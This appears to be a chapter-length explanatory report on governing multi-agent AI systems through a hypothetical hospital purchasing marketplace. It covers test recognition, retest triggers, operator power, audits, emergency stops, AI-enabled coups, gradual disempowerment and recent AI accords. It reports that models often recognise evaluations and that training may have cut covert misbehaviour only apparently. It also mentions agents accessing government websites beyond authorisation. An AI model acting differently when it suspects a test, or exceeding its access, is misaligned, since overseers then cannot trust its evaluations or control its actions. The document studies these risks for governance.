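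*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned suspecting a test in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. However, a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. *The Evaluation Differential* also describes training that reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test.

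Agents may find it especially easy to recognise tests of how they would use more power. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real life, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. For example, a purchasing agent would have good reason for suspicion if its budget suddenly grew a hundredfold. Testers can make the test less obvious by replaying real orders, raising the budget over several simulated months, and planting small tests in the live pilot. Comparing the agents' behaviour in planted and ordinary cases would show some differences, but it wouldn't show what they would do with power they have never held.

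Small simulations mislead even when agents take them seriously. The simulated marketplace may have no port strikes, no lawyers and no way to bribe a warehouse manager. If a danger cannot occur in the simulation, 300 clean runs put no upper bound on how often it will occur outside. For dangers that can occur there, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. After 300 clean runs, testers could multiply the 1% bound by five, for example, to get 5%. But nobody has a reliable way to choose the factor, so it is mainly useful for stopping people from reading 1% as a forecast.

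### What should trigger a retest

Approval applies to a particular society, but the marketplace's members can change that society the next day by switching models. If Chen's agents used the rule that eliminates the richest, switching from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Haiku 4.5 would raise average eliminations from 9% to 58%. Rewording a task can also change how agents behave. In X's experiments, agents with no rule gave inconsistent results across three equivalent wordings in over a third of cases, while the better software guard prevented violations under all three.

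Chen recommends recertifying a system whenever its model, prompts, organisation or rules change, and watching whether the same kind of agent keeps bearing the losses. The marketplace could use the following triggers, whose thresholds are illustrative.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| An agent gets a new model, prompt or tool | That agent, in shadow running |
| Agents responsible for 10% of orders have changed model since the last full test | All five power tests |
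| The number of agents or the total budget doubles | The rich-agent and overload tests |
| Members change a rule | The old and new rules, with everything else fixed |
| The operator or a large member gets a new owner | The coordinator test and the checks on common ownership |
| A severe breach or near miss occurs | The control that failed, with the marketplace one stage lower |
| A year passes without a full test | Everything |

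The 10% trigger has to count all changes since the last full test. Otherwise a large owner could move 9% of orders to a new model each month and replace the whole society within a year without setting it off.

The marketplace couldn't retest everything after every change, because 500 agents that each change model twice a year would produce about three changes a day. It could instead run new models in shadow mode and admit them together once a month. Urgent security fixes could go in immediately, with lower spending limits until testing is complete. Monthly admission would delay some improvements, and developers would have to keep old models available for a few extra weeks.

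A model may also change without the marketplace's operators knowing. Marsden and colleagues discarded and replaced five runs because they could not be sure which model had answered. Operators can't discard a month of real orders, so they should require model providers to announce changes, and they should regularly repeat a few fixed tests to look for unannounced changes.

Lock-in can make it hard to act on a failed retest. Returning the marketplace from the fourth stage to the third would cut its budget from $2 million a month to $50,000, so hospitals would need to buy almost everything elsewhere. The shutdown drill in the pilot should therefore require every hospital to order supplies without the marketplace for a week. If any hospital runs out of gloves, the marketplace should stay in the pilot, even if its agents have broken no rules.

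## Who controls the institution from outside

The marketplace's spending caps, votes and judges depend on software that runs on the operator's computers. If the members voted down a ranking rule that favours the operator's own glove supplier, an engineer with the administrator's password could install the rule that night and edit the voting record to match. No agent would have misbehaved, and the judges would see only the edited record.

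### The power of whoever runs the servers

Schneider calls the same problem in online communities "implicit feudalism", where people widely tolerate centralised rule with little accountability, both on big platforms and in small group chats. The people who run the servers, and those who employ them, have built rigid hierarchies into the spaces they offer others. Members of a group chat can usually argue with its administrator, but the software gives them no way to replace that person.

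Collective ownership does not ensure that members' decisions are carried out. Social.coop, a co-operative to which Schneider belongs, runs a server for the social network Mastodon. Its technical team has to carry out the members' decisions, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. The co-operative could hire a manager with the power to fire the team, but it relies on volunteers who receive small stipends.

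Schneider long favoured "modular politics", in which software would hold the administrator's powers and use them only as the community's chosen procedures allowed. One module might let members vote out an administrator, and another might require a random panel to approve each policy. Schneider now doubts that this approach will spread. The software is hard to build, and governments rarely give power to Decidim, a platform for citizen participation that works on this model. Organisations built on Aragon, a similar platform for blockchains, have suffered from gaming and hacking.

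Schneider more recently, and more reluctantly, suggests a "constitutional agent", an AI administrator that follows a plain-language constitution written by the community. A supermajority of members could override the agent. Plain language would help a hospital manager who can read a rule but can't program one. But the operator could still edit the text the agent reads or swap the model behind it. The model's developer would also gain some influence over every community that used the model.

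### Keys, audits, exits and appeals

The members could start by preventing the operator from changing the rules alone. Five parties, perhaps two buyers, two suppliers and a university, could each hold a key, and the software could refuse any rule change that too few of them had signed. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance per year of taking a bribe or losing the key to a hacker, and a 10% chance of being unreachable on any given night. If these chances are independent, the number of signatures required greatly affects both the risk that compromised keys are enough to change the rules and the risk that too few holders can be reached to approve a change.

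| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt or hacked keys are enough, per year | Chance that too few holders are reachable on a given night |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Three signatures look sensible for a rule change. One might be enough for a short pause, since a mistaken pause is fairly easy to undo. But shared keys restrain the operator only while the software checks the signatures, and an engineer with full control of the machines could replace that software. Another party should therefore run its own copy of the marketplace and compare the results. This couldn't prevent an override, but it could reveal one within minutes.

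An outside auditor can look for abuses that leave the written rules unchanged. The operator controls the logs, so the auditor should also run unannounced test searches. If the ranking program secretly favours one supplier in 2% of searches, 100 random tests have an 87% chance of including at least one such search, though the auditor still has to recognise it. An auditor whom the operator can dismiss has a reason to overlook abuses, so a levy on all members could pay for this work.

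The right to leave limits how badly the operator can treat a member. If moving to a rival would cost the hospital group $500,000, and the group plans five years ahead, the operator can overcharge it by almost $100,000 a year before leaving becomes worthwhile. If moving cost $50,000, the operator could overcharge it by almost $10,000 a year. Taking its order history along would make moving easier, but that history contains nothing about suppliers the group has never used. The group would also need those suppliers' reputations, signed by the marketplace, in a format that rivals accept. Members may also need to leave together, because a hospital that moves alone could find few suppliers on the rival marketplace.

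None of this helps people who never joined, such as a patient whose ward ran out of gloves or a supplier whose application the operator ignored. They need to be able to appeal to a body outside the marketplace that must answer them and can order the operator to act. A court could fine the operator or put a trustee in charge of its servers. An ombudsman who can only publish a report must rely on bad publicity to make the operator act.

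A more radical option is to have no single operator. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents on blockchains, where many computers check every instruction and users don't have to trust any one of them. No engineer could install the ranking rule overnight, but nobody could quickly stop a faulty program either. Its designers could include a way to pause it, but someone would then control that. Victims might also struggle to find anyone to sue.

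### What each boundary takes away

For an organisation that runs all its own agents, most of these questions are internal. It loses some control as soon as its agents deal with someone else's. Reid and colleagues trace these losses across the three settings they distinguish.

| Task | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations share a marketplace | Agents meet on the open internet |
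|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an agent | The organisation switches it off | The owner can switch it off, and the marketplace can shut it out | Nobody can enforce a shutdown everywhere |
| Undoing an action | The organisation can often reverse it | The other side must agree, or a dispute process must order it | There may be nobody to ask |
| Finding out what happened | The organisation holds all the logs | Each firm holds some of the logs, which may not fit together | Many agents have no identity that anyone can verify |
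| Testing the whole system | The organisation can build a full test | The firms must agree to a joint test | Nobody knows who will take part |
| Spotting harmful patterns | The organisation can watch every agent | The marketplace can, if its members share data | No one sits between the agents to watch them |

Reid and colleagues give an example of how much the first boundary matters. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises partway through the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. If the seller were another department, the company could simply cancel. But an outside seller may already have shipped the goods, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked the limit again before committing, and a cooling-off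 period would have given the company time to notice.

The operator of a shared marketplace can replace much of what members lose by requiring a common form of identity, combining the firms' signed logs and running joint tests. The operator has to lead the search for price-fixing, because a firm profits when its agent colludes and so has little reason to investigate. But each of these measures gives the operator more power. It can see the whole system and stop it, which the hospital group can no longer do. Reid and colleagues note that the members of a shared system can agree on the framework among themselves or accept terms set by a single party. If the operator sets the terms, it may omit the audit and the members' right to leave.

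An organisation can also have outside agents in its system without noticing. A hospital may believe that it runs every agent in its appointment system, but a patient's AI assistant might be requesting the appointment. If so, the agent that the hospital tested on people is now dealing with someone else's agent.

The open internet mostly lacks even the marketplace's replacements. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced over 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 human owners. Agents also increasingly rely on tools that other agents wrote. The share of published tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, among those using the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to software. If such a tool is malicious, there may be no review board to remove it.

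Organisations that want to operate there therefore have two main options. They can give an agent a narrow job with few tools, such as answering questions about a shop's catalogue. Or they can adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others that have done the same. Reid and colleagues call the second option polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities work in the same area. This approach still lacks a widely trusted issuer of identities for agents.

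### One ruler, several rulers or divided powers

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people needed a single sovereign to save them from disorder. Baronchelli disagrees that agents need one, but expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer an arrangement inspired by markets, in which different institutions hold different powers.

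Hobbes's case for a single authority is a good one in an emergency. Suppose a malicious instruction has reached 10 agents, and the number doubles every 10 minutes as they pass it on. An authority that can halt every marketplace within 10 minutes stops it at 20 agents. If four platforms need 90 minutes to reach one another, confirm the problem and agree on a halt, the instruction reaches 5,120 agents. Reid and colleagues also point out that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure, that nobody has brought the operators together to plan for one, and that an operator who ordered a wider halt might lack legal protection.

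A single authority would also settle disputes that fall between platforms, and everyone would know where to complain. Hobbes wanted no rival centres of judgment, and Cosmos Institute recounts that he likened corporations with independent judgment to worms in the entrails of a man. But one mistake by a single authority could affect every platform, and a hacker who stole its key could stop every hospital's orders at once. If it favoured one supplier, the others would have no other authority to turn to. It is also unclear who would restrain it. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Levinson, discusses the idea that law that binds states works differently from law that states impose on ordinary people. A marketplace can call on a court to enforce its rules, but there is no higher enforcer to make a sovereign obey its own constitution.

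Having several platforms would give people a choice. Each platform could act within seconds on its own servers, and a bad ranking rule on one would not affect the others. If one tried a better appeals process, the rest could copy it. This argument is convincing only if members can leave in practice, and having several platforms does little to solve problems that arise between them. Baronchelli recalls two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 whose pricing programs reacted to each other's prices until a book about fly biology cost $23,698,655.93. Amazon hosted both sellers and could have set a limit for both. Had each sold on its own platform, neither platform would have seen the whole feedback loop.

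Under divided powers, one body might run the marketplace, another audit it and a third hear appeals, with none able to do the others' jobs. Gowder (2023) proposes something similar for online platforms in *Platform Democracy Now!*. Several layers of councils would help make rules and judge disputes across the platform economy, and through them ordinary people would contribute knowledge and exercise control. Aviation is a more familiar model. Reid and colleagues observe that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and is routine because both countries follow a shared framework.

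Aviation had decades to work this out, however, and dividing powers among several bodies can leave gaps. The auditor may assume that the regulator is handling a complaint while the regulator waits for the auditor's report. Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by many agents together can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. If powers are divided, that person could easily find several offices that each have only part of the authority needed. One office should therefore have to accept every complaint and pass it on, with a deadline.

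The argument for speed supports letting one person order an emergency stop much better than it supports letting one person rule. A duty officer could cut the connections between marketplaces for two hours, under the same kind of limits as the official who can freeze agents within a single marketplace. The officer could still be wrong or corrupt, but two hours of unnecessary isolation would do far less damage than giving such a person permanent control of the rules.

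### How obedient agents could concentrate human power

Even if all of this works and every agent obeys its owner and the law, a few people could still end up with enormous power. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum essay, argues that AI which reliably does what its operators want gives those operators immense power, because they no longer need so many other people.

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI workers loyal to one person would remove that check. On the marketplace, an operator who wanted to cut off hospitals in a rebellious city would today need clerks, warehouse managers and drivers to cooperate. If agents and robots did those jobs, the operator might need only a password. The paper also warns about AI with secret loyalties, and about a few people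 having the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Its remedies include rules on legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several parties the means to resist.

People could lose influence over institutions without anyone planning a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. As AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, decision-makers face pressure to use fewer people or lose to competitors who do. The institutions then have less reason to serve human interests. For example, they expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

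People could try to use one kind of influence to protect another, perhaps by voting for laws that keep humans in certain jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to change both policy and public opinion. They think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even without any AI that seeks power. The argument is mainly about humanity losing influence rather than a small group gaining it, although owners of AI could gain a lot.

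Governing each agent society well might not prevent people from losing power. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that each handover of human judgment to agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled, while together the handovers disempower people. A hospital saves money by closing its purchasing office, but if every hospital does so, there could be nobody left who knows how to buy gloves without the marketplace, even if the marketplace passes every test.

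The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is from "institutions no longer need people" to "institutions stop serving them". Norway has drawn a lot of revenue from oil, which needs few workers, and has remained a democracy. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Its example offers some hope, but also suggests that with AI, too, it matters whether people have secure control of institutions before those institutions stop needing them.

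*Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay by the forum user nonplus (2026), gives the most specific recent estimate of human power concentration. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of both would get a risk of about 9% from these scenarios, plus any risk they saw in scenarios where either assumption fails.

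The 23% estimate combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Small changes in such inputs can greatly change the result. If a route to power requires four independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the whole route has a 6% chance. At 60% per step, that rises to 13%. The figure is therefore best read as one person's considered opinion that the danger is substantial.

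By nonplus's figures, more than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. If these figures are right, governments are both the main check on companies and the main danger. An emergency authority that let a government command every agent society in its country might therefore remove one risk by adding to a larger one.

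Competition between developers provides another check, at least for now. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (June 2026) judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another in capability. A customer who distrusted one could use another. Cotra fears this could change, especially if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

Elections might not reveal that power has shifted to a few people. In one scenario that researcher Rose Hadshar describes to 80,000 Hours, voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and are happy because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads. An outside controller answerable only through elections would be a weak check in that world. Courts, auditors and journalists would need their own access to records of what agents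 did and who instructed them.

### What governments and companies have agreed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it also includes protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

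The Accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The Accord alone gives nobody grounds to sue over a missed deadline. The signatories call it "morally binding", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president welcomed this approach and said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns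 day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms less favorably, as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Basu's headline calls the Accord a "constitution", but it is not one because it sets up no body that could enforce it.

Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the proposal leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. This objection is harder to dismiss because, days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An outside auditor who reports only to the board could find such an incident without the affected agency hearing about it.

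The Accord could still help with agent groups that one developer runs. OpenAI operated all of the agents in the July attack, so good internal controls and a competent auditor might have caught them sooner. The Accord would help much less with the marketplace, where hundreds of firms own the agents and the operator has not signed any agreement.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9 with a different set of signatories. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts may be the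 most useful part for agent societies, because a failure that begins on one platform can reach another before anyone there knows about it.

Some guidance deals with agents more directly. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued advice on adopting agents carefully, and the security organisation OWASP lists the ten main risks of agents. Reid and colleagues class all three as guidance on single agents, but some of it also applies to groups. They draw on Singapore's framework for ways of tracing a malicious instruction from one agent to the next, and on OWASP's list for attacks that exploit terms two agents understand differently. All of this guidance is advisory, so organisations can ignore it.

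Binding law mostly addresses people and companies. The European Union's AI Act places duties on those who provide or deploy AI systems and models. Contract and competition law apply to firms that use agents, but Reid and colleagues note that lawyers have yet to work out how many general principles apply to agents' actions. For example, if ten suppliers' agents end up charging high prices without an agreement or instructions from their owners, it may be impossible to find a decisive culprit.

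Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, suggest that the difficulty arises because laws and norms deal with individuals or organisations, and a swarm is neither. They interview the philosopher Christian List, who helped to develop the idea that companies and states are agents with goals. That idea might help a court to describe what the ten agents did together, but it would not identify anyone to repay the hospitals, for the same reasons that legal personhood is a poor substitute for an owner.

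| Agreement or law | Legally binding? | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Six companies and their most advanced models |
| Paris Call | No | The countries and companies that signed |
| Guidance from Singapore, the Five Eyes and OWASP | No | Organisations that use agents, mostly considered one at a time |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Those who provide or deploy AI systems and models |
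| Contract and competition law | Yes | People and companies, with unsettled duties for what their agents do together |
| A marketplace's membership agreement | Yes, between those who sign it | The owners of a particular group of agents |

Of these, only the membership agreement is both binding and written for a particular group of agents. It can require joint tests, shared logs and a process for disputes, and a court can enforce it. But the operator often writes it, and patients have no part in it. Without having to define a swarm, a legislature could require every agreement above a certain size to provide for an outside auditor, a right to leave with usable records, and an appeal open to people who never signed.
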